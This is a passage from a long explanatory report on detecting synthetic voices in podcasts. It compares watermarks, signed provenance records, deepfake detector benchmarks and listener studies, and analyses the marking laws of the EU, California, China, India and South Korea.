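|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 594 | 40% |
| 50% | 300 | 300 | 1.3% |
| 95% | 570 | 30 | 0.7% |

A show counts as signed in this table only if its signature still matches the file the listener receives. A show whose producer signs every episode could therefore be discarded because the hosting service inserted an advertisement afterward. Episodes recorded before signing tools existed would also fail, unless somebody signed them later.

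People with good reasons for not signing their audio would lose out too. Young and colleagues note that secure online signing is unavailable or undesirable in some high-risk situations, and call for signing devices that work where internet access is intermittent. Until such devices are common, an app that trusted only signed audio might discard an interview recorded in a war zone but accept a studio show. Young and colleagues also recommend research on how to keep authentic media from being discredited when it lacks provenance.

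Requiring a signature makes more sense for a single publisher that always signs. If a broadcaster signs every bulletin and its own app delivers the files unchanged, an unsigned bulletin in that app is suspicious, because *m* and *r* are both close to 1 for the broadcaster's genuine files. Listeners can't use that reasoning to judge a new show from an unknown producer.

### Detectors on current synthetic voices

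A detector can examine the 880 shows in which a watermark decoder finds nothing. Its accuracy is hard to establish from advertising because, according to Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, every vendor reports around 99% accuracy on a test set it controls.

Podonos runs a comparison in which only it knows the correct answers. The test has 4,524 short English clips in six file formats. Half are human speech and half come from about 25 current voice generators. By October 2026, it covered 28 detectors, 13 of which were at least 95% accurate. The results below come from Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*:

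| Detector | Human speech wrongly flagged | Synthetic speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| NII AntiDeepfake (open model) | 0.4% | 58.6% |

Most of the open models were close to guessing, and one labelled every clip as fake. The choice of detector therefore matters enormously.

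The best scores should be treated with some caution. Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, the vendor in first place. Most commercial vendors, including Neural Defend, ran their own detectors and sent Podonos the answers, and vendors can see a result before deciding whether to publish it. The human speech came from three public collections that developers may have used for training, and the clips averaged under five seconds. Reality Defender's result, at the other end of the table, may come from an old version of its product, because Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* reported the same 53.7% false positive rate when the leaderboard began in May.

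A smaller test by The New York Times was also fairly favourable to audio detectors. In *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, Thompson reports that seven of the tools could check audio, and that the best two recognised synthetic voices even in heavily altered files. All seven correctly identified a reporter reading an AI-written script as a real voice, so a detector could label a podcast human-made even if software wrote every word. Thompson still concluded that none of the tools was reliable enough for a definitive ruling.

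A 2025 competition, described in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025), was much harder. Competitors had no access to the test audio, which included real podcasts, phone calls, old radio recordings and digitised cassettes. The winning detector caught 79% of unaltered synthetic clips and wrongly flagged 5% of human ones. It caught 67% of synthetic clips after the organisers processed them with methods such as compression and resampling, and 39% after they disguised the clips with car noise or echo, or by re-recording them from a loudspeaker. The false positive rate stayed between 5% and 8%, but the organisers did not process the human recordings, so the test does not show how often further compression causes false positives.

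Today's best commercial detectors would probably beat that result, since the field has improved quickly. The competition audio resembled the variety an aggregator receives more closely than the Podonos clips did, so accuracy on podcasts may fall between the two results.

### Compression and unfamiliar sources

Compression at normal podcast bitrates makes a good detector only somewhat less accurate. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026) reports equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the threshold where a detector's false positive and miss rates are equal. For one detector, the rate on real-world recordings rose from 7.5% before compression to 9.2% after MP3, AAC or Opus compression at 96 kbps, and to 27.4% at 12 kbps, far below normal podcast bitrates.

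The same detector did worse after neural codecs, with an average error rate of 25.4% across seven of them. Developers often train detectors on human speech that a neural codec has rebuilt, labelling it fake, as a substitute for output from generators that use such codecs. Abdullah and colleagues found that detectors trained this way did worst. One detector's error rate rose from 1.0% on original audio to an average of 51.2% after neural codecs, no better than guessing. These detectors often called the rebuilt human speech fake, and could do the same to a podcaster's real voice after a clean-up tool has regenerated it. Abdullah and colleagues trained their own detector to give similar results before and after neural compression, and its error rate after neural codecs averaged 12.8%, compared with 28.7% for earlier detectors.

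*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) suggests why detectors make mistakes on heavily compressed audio. All three models it examined mistook compression damage for signs of synthesis, and one also treated unusually clean silence as evidence of a fake. Many podcast editors mute the pauses between sentences, which might trigger such a detector, although the study did not test this.

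New generators are a persistent problem for detectors, which learn from the generators available when they are trained. In the SAFE competition, the winner's results imply that it caught nearly all clips from ElevenLabs but only about 41% from a generator called Edge. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, likewise found that detectors effective against one new speech model could fail against another. They work for UncovAI and report near-perfect results for its detector. For music, *Echoes* (2026) measured the effect directly by leaving one provider at a time out of the training data. The equal error rate averaged 22.3% on the missing provider, 7.3 percentage points higher than when the detector had trained on it.

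Detectors also make errors on unfamiliar human recordings. In a 2026 competition, one detector caught nearly all the synthetic speech but wrongly flagged 11.25% of real recordings from an unfamiliar source, according to *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). A podcast directory receives recordings from thousands of unfamiliar rooms and microphones.

Four commercial detectors have error rates of 0.38% to 0.79% on ASVspoof 5, a public test set that includes MP3 and M4A files. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) quotes these rates from the leaderboard Speech DF Arena. But the leaderboard's paper, *Speech DF Arena* (2025), reports that many models do well on particular datasets but struggle with unseen ones.

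### What a detector adds to a mark

A detector can also classify episodes published before watermarking began, but its results are less certain than those from a well-designed watermark. It therefore makes sense to look for marks first and run a detector on the episodes that have none.

For the 1,000 shows in the first example, the benefit depends on whose error rates apply. The table assumes that a decoder catches 120 synthetic shows with no false alarms, and that a detector then examines the other 880:

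| Method | Synthetic shows caught, of 400 | Human-made shows wrongly flagged, of 600 | Chance that an unflagged show is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks only | 120 | 0 | 32% |
| Marks, then the SAFE winner at its rates for disguised audio | 229 | 48 | 24% |
| Marks, then the SAFE winner at its rates for processed audio | 308 | 42 | 14% |
| Marks, then Resemble DETECT-3B Omni at its Podonos rates | 396 | 15 | 0.7% |

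Even the worst of these detectors caught nearly as many synthetic shows as the marks did, but all of them wrongly flagged some human-made shows. If 36,000 of the 60,000 new episodes each day were human-made, a detector with a 2.5% false positive rate would wrongly flag 900 of them daily. An aggregator might reasonably use such a detector to choose shows for human review, but should not automatically remove or label shows based on its results.

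The last row is probably too optimistic, because the shows that reach the detector are not a random sample. They include shows whose makers deliberately avoided marks, and some of those makers will also test their audio against detectors and change it until it passes. Young and colleagues suggest restricting detector access to trusted partners, limiting the number of requests and hiding the confidence scores, so that attackers learn less.

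Watermarks in the training data can also make a detector worse at finding unmarked synthetic speech. When Müller and Debus tested detectors on unmarked real-world recordings, the one trained on watermarked fakes had an equal error rate of 27.4%, compared with 18.7% for the one trained without watermarks. Their retraining method lowered the rate to 17.4%. An aggregator that wants to combine marks with a detector should therefore ask whether the detector's developers used this method.

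Better detectors also create what Young and colleagues call a paradox. As a detector becomes more accurate, people trust it more, so its remaining mistakes do more damage. People would still question a fake interview that passed a poor detector, but they might not question one that passed a detector with a 99.9% success rate.

### What listeners can hear

In most tests, listeners recognise synthetic voices better than chance, but not well enough to make up for missing marks. The largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online game with speech from 138 systems. They correctly identified 71.2% of synthetic clips and 64.1% of human ones. In a similar 2021 study, both figures were about 73%.

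Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. This is plausible, but the two studies used different human recordings, which may explain some of the drop. The result for synthetic speech was stable overall but differed between generators. Listeners caught only 61.3% of clips from commercial services, and the game was designed to play clips from difficult systems more often.

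Clones of real people are especially convincing. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs to clone 220 speakers. Listeners who heard a real voice followed by its clone said both were the same person about 80% of the time. A separate group judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Knowing a host's voice might therefore not protect a listener from an imitation, although the listeners in this study heard strangers.

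Expertise and training offer limited help. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners detected 94% of synthetic English sentences from an older generator but only 65% of those from ElevenLabs. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), thirty people got no better at telling AI speech from human speech after training. Players in Müller and Choong's game did improve, from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. The feedback they got after every clip may have helped, but the score may also have risen because weaker players gave up sooner.

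Most of these tests used clips of a few seconds, far shorter than a typical podcast. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) adds that shifts in a speaker's identity or accent are much harder to notice in short samples. An attentive listener might therefore identify a forty-minute synthetic conversation more reliably than the experiments suggest.

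Episodes that mix real and synthetic speech are likely to be harder for listeners to judge. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that accuracy falls between 60% and 80% in many studies, but was as low as 16% in one that combined real and synthetic speech in the same recording. A genuine interview with a few invented sentences would be a similar case. Context matters too. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), only 37.5% of listeners' answers about recordings of scam calls were correct, which is worse than guessing.

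### How labels affect the shows without them

Listeners who see "AI-generated" on some shows may assume that the others are human-made. In the first example, they would be wrong about 280 of the 880 unlabelled shows. Labelling 120 shows correctly could therefore make some listeners more likely to mistake those 280 for human-made than if there were no labels.

Psychologists have observed this "implied truth effect" with warnings on disputed content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research that found that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after the labelling policy is explained to them. A note in a podcast app saying that unlabelled shows may still be synthetic might therefore not prevent the effect.

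An experiment with AI labels on images, described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), found something similar. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But people also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. They treated a label about how the image was made as information about whether the claim was true. A podcast label could mislead in the same way, since both human and synthetic voices can read out true or false stories.

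Labels can also make people overestimate how much AI contributed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites a study in which participants distrusted AI-labelled headlines even when they were true, because they assumed that AI had written the whole text. Listeners might make the same assumption about a human interview that is labelled because its introduction is synthetic.

These labelling experiments used images and text. The closest evidence from audio is *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), which used no labels but varied which voices people heard together. Listeners judged human voices to be human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic AI voices, which are fairly easy to recognise. They judged the same recordings to be human 62% of the time when the other voices were convincing clones.

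Listeners were also more likely to call the clones human when the experiment included the generic AI voices (70% of the time) than when they heard only clones and real people (58%). Each version of the experiment had a different group of fifty people, so part of the gap may reflect who took part. If the effect is real, a feed full of obviously synthetic shows could make a good clone more believable even if no app labels anything.

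## Laws and proposals that depend on marks

The European Union, California, China and India now require companies to mark synthetic audio. These laws should increase the share of synthetic podcast episodes that are marked when they are made, but they do much less to keep the marks intact until the episodes reach listeners. California will ban large platforms from stripping marks starting in January 2027, but the ban probably does not cover most podcast hosts, and the EU's marking rule contains no such ban. California also requires marks that are harder to remove than any that independent researchers have tested.

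| Law | Who has the duty | What they must do with audio | From | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that build generators | Add a machine-readable mark | August 2026, or December for existing systems | The mark survives and somebody looks for it |
| EU AI Act | Professional users of generators | Disclose deepfakes | August 2026 | Users are honest |
| California | Companies that build generators | Add a hidden disclosure and offer a free checking tool | August 2026, rewritten in September | A mark can be extraordinarily hard to remove |
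| California | Large platforms | Keep and display provenance data | January 2027 | The data is in a standard format and stays valid |
| California | Makers of recording devices | Record the device and time by default | January 2028 | Editing software passes the record on |
| China | Generators and platforms | Add a notice and metadata, and check uploads | September 2025 | Platforms can recognise unmarked synthetic audio |
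| India | Online services | Add a spoken notice at the start, and metadata | February 2026 | Nobody cuts off the opening |
| South Korea | AI businesses | Tell people that AI made the output | January 2026 | The business controls how people receive the audio |

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires AI generators to mark their output, has applied since 2 August 2026. Generators on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

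The Act distinguishes providers, the companies that build generators, from deployers, the people and organisations that use them professionally. Providers must mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account the cost and the state of the art. The duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the recording. For example, an AI tool that removes traffic noise from an interview would normally be exempt.

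Deployers must tell the public about deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A clone of a politician's voice clearly qualifies. A podcaster who narrates in a clone of their own voice probably has to disclose it too. But a bulk-produced biography show with an invented narrator may not count as a deepfake, because the narrator doesn't resemble any particular person.

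The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that deployers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. That duty covers published text, not speech, so the generator's hidden mark may be the only disclosure that Article 50 requires for much of the synthetic audio in podcast feeds. Listeners would learn of the mark only if an app checked for it, and Article 50 does not require podcast apps to check or podcast hosts to preserve it.

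### The code of practice

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including 82 that signed the section for providers. These figures do not measure the code's coverage of synthetic audio, because a signatory may generate only text or images.

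The experts who drafted the code accepted that no single marking technique can meet all of the Act's requirements. According to Jones Day's *European Commission publishes final code of practice* (2026), signatories must therefore use at least two layers of marking where necessary. The law firm PLMJ describes the main layers as digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Fingerprinting and logging, which record what a company's model produced, supplement these layers.

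Signed records and watermarks work fairly well together for podcasts because they fail for different reasons. If someone inserts an advertisement, the file no longer matches the hash in its signed record, but the watermark remains in the speech. Changing the speed can make the watermark undetectable, even when the editing program carries the record over. However, a speech enhancer that generates a new waveform may erase the watermark and also save the new file without the old record. Because a single edit can remove both, they give much less protection together than they would if their failures were independent.

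The meaning of "where necessary" is also open to dispute. For example, OpenAI watermarks its synthetic speech, which complies only if one layer of marking is enough for audio.

Signatories are also expected to provide a means of detection that users, authorities and researchers can use. The final code softened a proposed duty to make watermarks publicly readable. This change has a technical justification, because San Roman and colleagues showed that attackers with a decoder's parameters can remove a watermark with little damage to the sound. But aggregators may need a separate service for each generator instead of one decoder that they can run themselves.

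The first draft of the code, published in December 2025, proposed a spoken notice for audio-only deepfakes. Short clips would have one at the start, and longer audio such as podcasts would repeat it in the middle and at the end. Repetition makes an excerpt more likely to include a notice, but a forty-second excerpt from a forty-minute show would usually still miss all three. The final code also offers deployers an optional EU icon in three variants, but somebody listening in a car wouldn't see it.

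The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years. That is a long interval for audio watermarks, since much of the evidence about neural codecs and speech enhancers appeared in 2026 alone.

### California's rules for generators

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. On 30 September the governor signed SB 1000, which rewrote the act and applied immediately. The original act covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removes that threshold (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026), so anyone who produces a generator that the public can use in California now has to comply. The original act had not covered most small voice-cloning services or publishers of open-weight speech models.

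The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires a "latent disclosure", meaning a hidden mark, in any audio that the system creates or alters. The mark must convey, directly or through a link to a permanent website, the company's name, the name and version of the system, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content.

An audio watermark can hold so little data that being able to link to the required details matters a great deal. A company that generates 10 million files a day would need about 36.5 billion identifiers over ten years, so each identifier would take 36 bits. AudioSeal's 16-bit message is far too short for that, but the 128 bits of UPLEX's *audiowmark* would be ample. The company could instead put the details in a signed record and use a short watermark that identifies only the generator. But if a host removed the record, the remaining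 watermark would not contain everything the law requires.

SB 1000 exempts "minor modifications", including cropping, file conversion, and "denoising and removal of background noise in audio". This matches Betella's view that clean-up needs no disclosure, and it should spare honest producers some misleading labels. But because the exemption depends on a tool's purpose rather than its method, software that regenerates a speaker's entire voice to remove noise could qualify, even though its output is technically synthetic and it may have erased another company's watermark. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), which supported most of the bill, criticised this exemption.

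Each company must also offer a free checking tool, or direct users to another organisation's tool that can read its marks. The tool must accept an uploaded file or a link, and other software must be able to use it automatically. Podcast feeds contain a link to every episode, so an aggregator could in principle submit them all. The company may restrict access to protect its system's security or prevent malicious use. A limit of a few checks a day would be harder to justify if it were only meant to save money.

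### Open-weight speech models in California

A company that licenses its generator must tell the licensee about the law. If the company learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. The company has no duty to monitor licensees, so these provisions hardly affect somebody who downloads a speech model anonymously and deletes the watermarking step.

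From January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) prohibits websites that offer generators for download from knowingly making available one that adds no disclosures. This could push model publishers to include a watermark by default, and many users will never remove it. But the websites do not control what users do to the copies they download.

AB 853 also set a penalty of $5,000 per violation and made each day a separate violation. A year of noncompliance would cost about $1.8 million, which could close a small voice-cloning company but would be a minor expense for Google.

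### Large platforms from January 2027

California has also amended platforms' duties before they take effect. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), requires large platforms to detect provenance data and tell users whether that data identifies content as AI-generated or as captured by a device. Platforms must also name the generator or device and show whether the content has a digital signature.

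AB 853 applied to data "embedded into or attached to" content, and AB 2713 adds data "otherwise associated with" it. The added wording could cover a signed record that is kept online and that software finds through a watermark. If so, a platform might have to decode watermarks as well as read the tags in a file.

Platforms also must not knowingly strip provenance data or signatures, as far as technically feasible. AB 853 applied the ban to uploading and distribution, and AB 2713 extends it to downloads. The extension addresses the loss of marks that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in files downloaded from social platforms.

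A platform that re-encodes a podcast clip could copy the old C2PA record into the new file and argue that it had stripped nothing, even though the record would be invalid because its hash would no longer match. AB 2713 does not require the platform to sign the new version, but it does require the display to indicate an AI or device origin "reliably". This gives platforms a reason to check the record when a file arrives and add their own signature after re-encoding.

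California requires platforms to show whether any provenance data is present. This also conflicts with advice from Young and colleagues at Microsoft, who want public tools to show only high-confidence results. A platform could reconcile the two by reporting that a record exists but no longer matches the file. Many viewers would probably not understand that message, and some might take it as evidence of fraud.

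The biggest gap for synthetic speech comes from a difference in wording between the two new laws. SB 1000 requires generators to follow "widely recognized industry standards". AB 2713 imposes duties on platforms only for data that follows specifications from "an established standards-setting body". A watermark such as SynthID, which Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs all use, might pass the first test but fail the second, because a company developed it. OpenAI's speech has no signed record, so a platform could argue that it may ignore the watermark, which is the only mark in that audio. ElevenLabs' plan to register SynthID as a C2PA soft binding could weaken that argument.

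State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1000, was trying to close a similar gap. In a statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), he warned that platforms would not read new kinds of mark incompatible with existing standards. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark" among the protections signed that day. If this refers to AB 2713, it overstates the ban, which applies only to large platforms and only to marks in a standard format.

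### Whether podcast hosts and apps count as platforms

AB 853's definition of a large online platform covers four types of service: social media, file sharing, mass messaging and stand-alone search engines. To qualify, a service must distribute material to people who did not help make it and must have had more than two million unique monthly users during the previous year. The definition does not mention podcast hosts or podcast apps, and SB 1000 did not change it.

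YouTube almost certainly qualifies as social media, and so do Instagram and TikTok, where fans post clips. From January, these companies will therefore have duties covering some podcast audio, including the audio in videos YouTube makes from imported feeds.

Podcast hosting companies are harder to classify. A company like Buzzsprout literally shares files, since it stores them and sends them to people who did not make them. But "file sharing" usually suggests a service where people exchange files with one another. The drafting history also favours this narrower reading. An early version of the bill covered any "content-sharing platform", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 853*. The legislature replaced that phrase, which fits a podcast host much better, with "file-sharing platform".

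It is also unclear who counts as a host's user. Somebody who plays an episode in Apple Podcasts receives the file from the host without visiting its website or knowing its name. A large host could easily pass two million users if these listeners count, but probably no host would if only podcasters with accounts do.

Apple Podcasts and Overcast mostly display information from feeds and leave the audio with the host, so they look more like directories than file-sharing services. They let people search for shows, but a search feature within an app isn't a "stand-alone search engine". Spotify has a large enough audience and stores its own copies of some podcasts, but streaming is not one of the four named types. The state could argue that Spotify's comment features make it social media, but the argument would be weak.

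A literal reading would therefore cover a fan's clip on TikTok but not the full episode in most podcast apps. A court could read "file-sharing" more broadly. Until one does, a cautious host could leave uploaded files unchanged, as Captivate already does.

A podcast company that builds its own AI narration tool still has duties as a generator, because SB 1000 applies to the tool whatever the company's size. For the same reason, Meta would have to mark the podcasts that its Muse researches, voices and hosts itself.

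### Recording devices from January 2028

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026) describes California's aim as labelling all AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently. The "real" label depends on AB 853's rules for capture devices, which include voice recorders and phones with microphones.

Any recording device model that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California from 2028 must, by default, embed a hidden disclosure of the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the date and time. Manufacturers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards. The requirement doesn't cover older models, so a podcaster can keep using a recorder bought in 2027.

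AB 853's rules for capture devices fit a reporter with a pocket recorder better than a typical studio. A USB microphone sends sound to a computer but cannot record by itself, so it is probably not a capture device. A laptop can record audio and might be one, although the law's examples are cameras, phones and voice recorders. The law also does not require editing programs to keep a recorder's disclosure when they export the finished MP3, the step where the disclosure is most likely to be lost.

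Even when the disclosure survives, it identifies only a device and a time. The device could have recorded synthetic speech played through a loudspeaker, so these rules cannot establish that speech is real.

### China, India and South Korea

Asian governments rely more on notices that people can hear or see. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require generators to put a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal at the start, end or a suitable point in the middle of the audio, or to show a notice in the app. A national standard sets the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Generators must also write the source into the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, so the only compulsory hidden mark is metadata, the kind that conversion software drops most easily.

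China's measures require more of platforms than California's do. A platform must check uploads for metadata and label marked content as synthetic. If it finds no metadata but the user declares the content synthetic, it labels the content as possibly synthetic. If it finds other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected synthetic. Three levels express uncertainty better than a yes-or-no label, but the third depends on detectors, which wrongly flag some human speech. A customer who accepts responsibility for labelling the content can also request a copy without the audible notice, and the generator must then keep a log for at least six months.

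India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic audio must put a prominent spoken disclosure at the start and, as far as technically feasible, add permanent metadata or a similar technical mark with a unique identifier. Large social media companies must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to verify the answer. The October 2025 draft would have required the disclosure to cover the first 10% of any audio, or four minutes of a forty-minute podcast, but the government dropped that figure. The final rule is much less burdensome, but anyone can remove a short opening notice in a few seconds with free editing software. The rules also exempt good-faith editing such as noise reduction, so India, like California and the EU, does not treat ordinary clean-up as synthesis.

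South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts the duty to disclose synthetic output on businesses that develop AI or offer it in products and services. They may use a machine-readable mark for ordinary synthetic output if they also inform people at least once in words, but realistic deepfakes need a notice that people can clearly perceive. A podcaster who only uses a voice tool is generally a user rather than an AI business, and so can lawfully publish synthetic narration without the notice. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

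### Proposals in Washington and London

The COPIED Act, which US senators reintroduced in April 2025, would have the government's standards institute develop guidelines for watermarks and provenance data. It would require makers of AI tools to let users attach provenance information, and it would restrict the removal of that information. This option is much weaker than California's duty to mark everything, because a bulk publisher who wants to hide the use of AI would decline it. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. In the United Kingdom, the government's December 2024 copyright consultation asked how developers should label AI output, but it created no duty to label.

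### "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove"

SB 1000 requires California's hidden disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". A signed record alone cannot meet that standard, because anyone can delete the tag that contains it. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that C2PA makes tampering evident but does not prevent people from removing embedded metadata.

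Watermarks come closer to meeting the standard, since ordinary podcast compression rarely removes them. But Zhong and colleagues erased nearly all traces of five watermarks without knowing their designs. That may be difficult for a casual user, but not extraordinarily difficult for someone who can run published software. SB 1000 added the words "or tamper with", which raise the standard further because attackers can also overwrite one watermark with another. Zhong and colleagues did not test SynthID, which could be more resistant.

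California's lawmakers knew about these weaknesses. Becker concedes in his statement that some kinds of mark cannot yet withstand compression or spoofing. The committee's analysis of SB 1000 describes watermarking as "in its infancy" and says a person can forge a mark by running a genuine image or video through a generator that returns it almost unchanged. These assessments are too pessimistic about ordinary audio compression but right about forgery.

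The duty applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible", so its reach depends heavily on how courts read that phrase. A company might argue that the law does not require a watermark, since none is extraordinarily hard to remove. That reading would defeat the purpose of the act. A more sensible reading would require the most durable mark that current technology allows, so the duty would become stricter as watermarks improve. Even then, a regulator would have to decide whether 98% survival after MP3 compression is good enough, and whether failure after a neural codec matters.

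Neither SB 1000 nor Article 50 specifies a survival rate or a false positive rate. A company could make a watermark seem more durable by lowering its detection threshold, but the decoder would then flag more human speech. A better rule would name the kinds of processing a mark must survive, the share of files in which it must survive them, and the maximum share of unmarked recordings the decoder may flag. For podcasts, the list of processing could start with MP3 and AAC at common bitrates, repeated re-encoding, speed changes and widely used clean-up tools. Regulators could update the list without changing the statute.

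No wording of these laws can stop the most capable attackers, but the laws can still be useful for the large volume of synthetic audio whose makers have no strong reason to hide its origin.

### The case for compulsory marks

Voluntary marking can stall while each side waits for the other to act first, as Betella says happened with earlier podcast tags. California's law puts duties on both generators and platforms, so neither has to wait. According to the findings in SB 1000, provenance needs shared technical standards to be reliable at scale. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the working group for the EU code's provider section called the European and Californian rules aligned. This alignment should let a company build one marking system for both.

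The timing of recent changes suggests that legal deadlines have an effect. ElevenLabs and OpenAI both began watermarking their audio in the weeks before the two laws took effect, OpenAI just two days before. Other pressures may have contributed, but both companies had offered synthetic speech for years before they adopted SynthID.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued when the code appeared that Europeans have a right to know whether AI made or altered what they hear, especially when it could affect public debate. That is a strong reason to disclose that a politician's voice was cloned, but a weaker reason to use hidden marks, which inform the public only if an app displays them.

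Lawmakers disagreed with some of their own supporters about visible labels. SB 1000 removed a requirement that generators offer users an optional visible or audible disclosure. Becker explained that visible labels can imply that everything without a label is authentic, which fits research on the implied truth effect. CITED objected that such disclosures are the easiest way for people to learn where content came from. This objection is reasonable for podcasts, because a spoken notice works in every app while a hidden mark currently works in hardly any. Removing the option also doesn't prevent the effect that worries Becker, because platforms can create the same false impression when they turn hidden marks into labels.

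### Signed records and confidential sources

A record that helps prove where audio came from can also help identify the person who made it. Suppose an employee records a meeting on a phone made under California's 2028 rules and gives the file to a journalist. The disclosure does not have to include a name, but it shows the phone's model and the exact time. If six people attended the meeting and only one owns that model, the employer can identify the source.

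A journalist may use AI to disguise a whistleblower's voice by replacing it, which is a much larger change than removing noise. Under SB 1000, the recording would carry a unique identifier, and the company that ran the tool might be able to link it to an account. The mark would also label a genuine interview as AI-altered, which would help anyone who wanted to dismiss it.

The laws contain several privacy protections. Under AB 853, the recorder's disclosure is on by default, but users can turn it off. SB 1000 forbids checking tools from revealing personal information unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. The person must first be warned that embedded information "cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation". PLMJ reports that, under the EU code, any additional metadata should contain no personal or commercial data. C2PA leaves identity out of its core standard, and the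 human rights organisation WITNESS has long argued that provenance should describe how media was made, not who made it.

These replies address identification by name better than identification from context, as in the case of the phone. AB 853 tells manufacturers to include just such context, the device's model and the recording time. Turning the disclosure off protects the source but leaves the recording without the mark that California's system uses to label real content as real. People with good reason to fear identification would then have the most trouble getting their recordings believed.

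AB 2713 may also make it difficult for platforms to protect a source's identity. The law has an exception under which a platform's duties to detect and display data do not require it to keep personal information. But that exception does not mention the separate ban on stripping digital signatures, which the law defines as identifying "the user or entity" that signed. If a frightened source asked a platform to remove the signature from a recording but leave the recording online, the platform could break the law by agreeing. Deleting the post would avoid the legal problem but also remove the evidence.

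Disability Rights California also raised a privacy objection about synthetic voices. People with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy may use AI speech in place of their own. The group told the committee that labelling this speech could misrepresent words a person wrote as synthetic content and reveal the speaker's disability. It asked for audio-based assistive tools to be exempt.

Becker feared that deceivers would exploit a full exemption for assistive systems, and first proposed that the hidden mark should show whether a system was mainly assistive. This would have distinguished people who speak through these systems from bulk publishers, but it would also have made the speakers' disabilities easier to infer. The final law exempts mainly assistive systems until January 2029, then requires their marks to show that they are mainly assistive.
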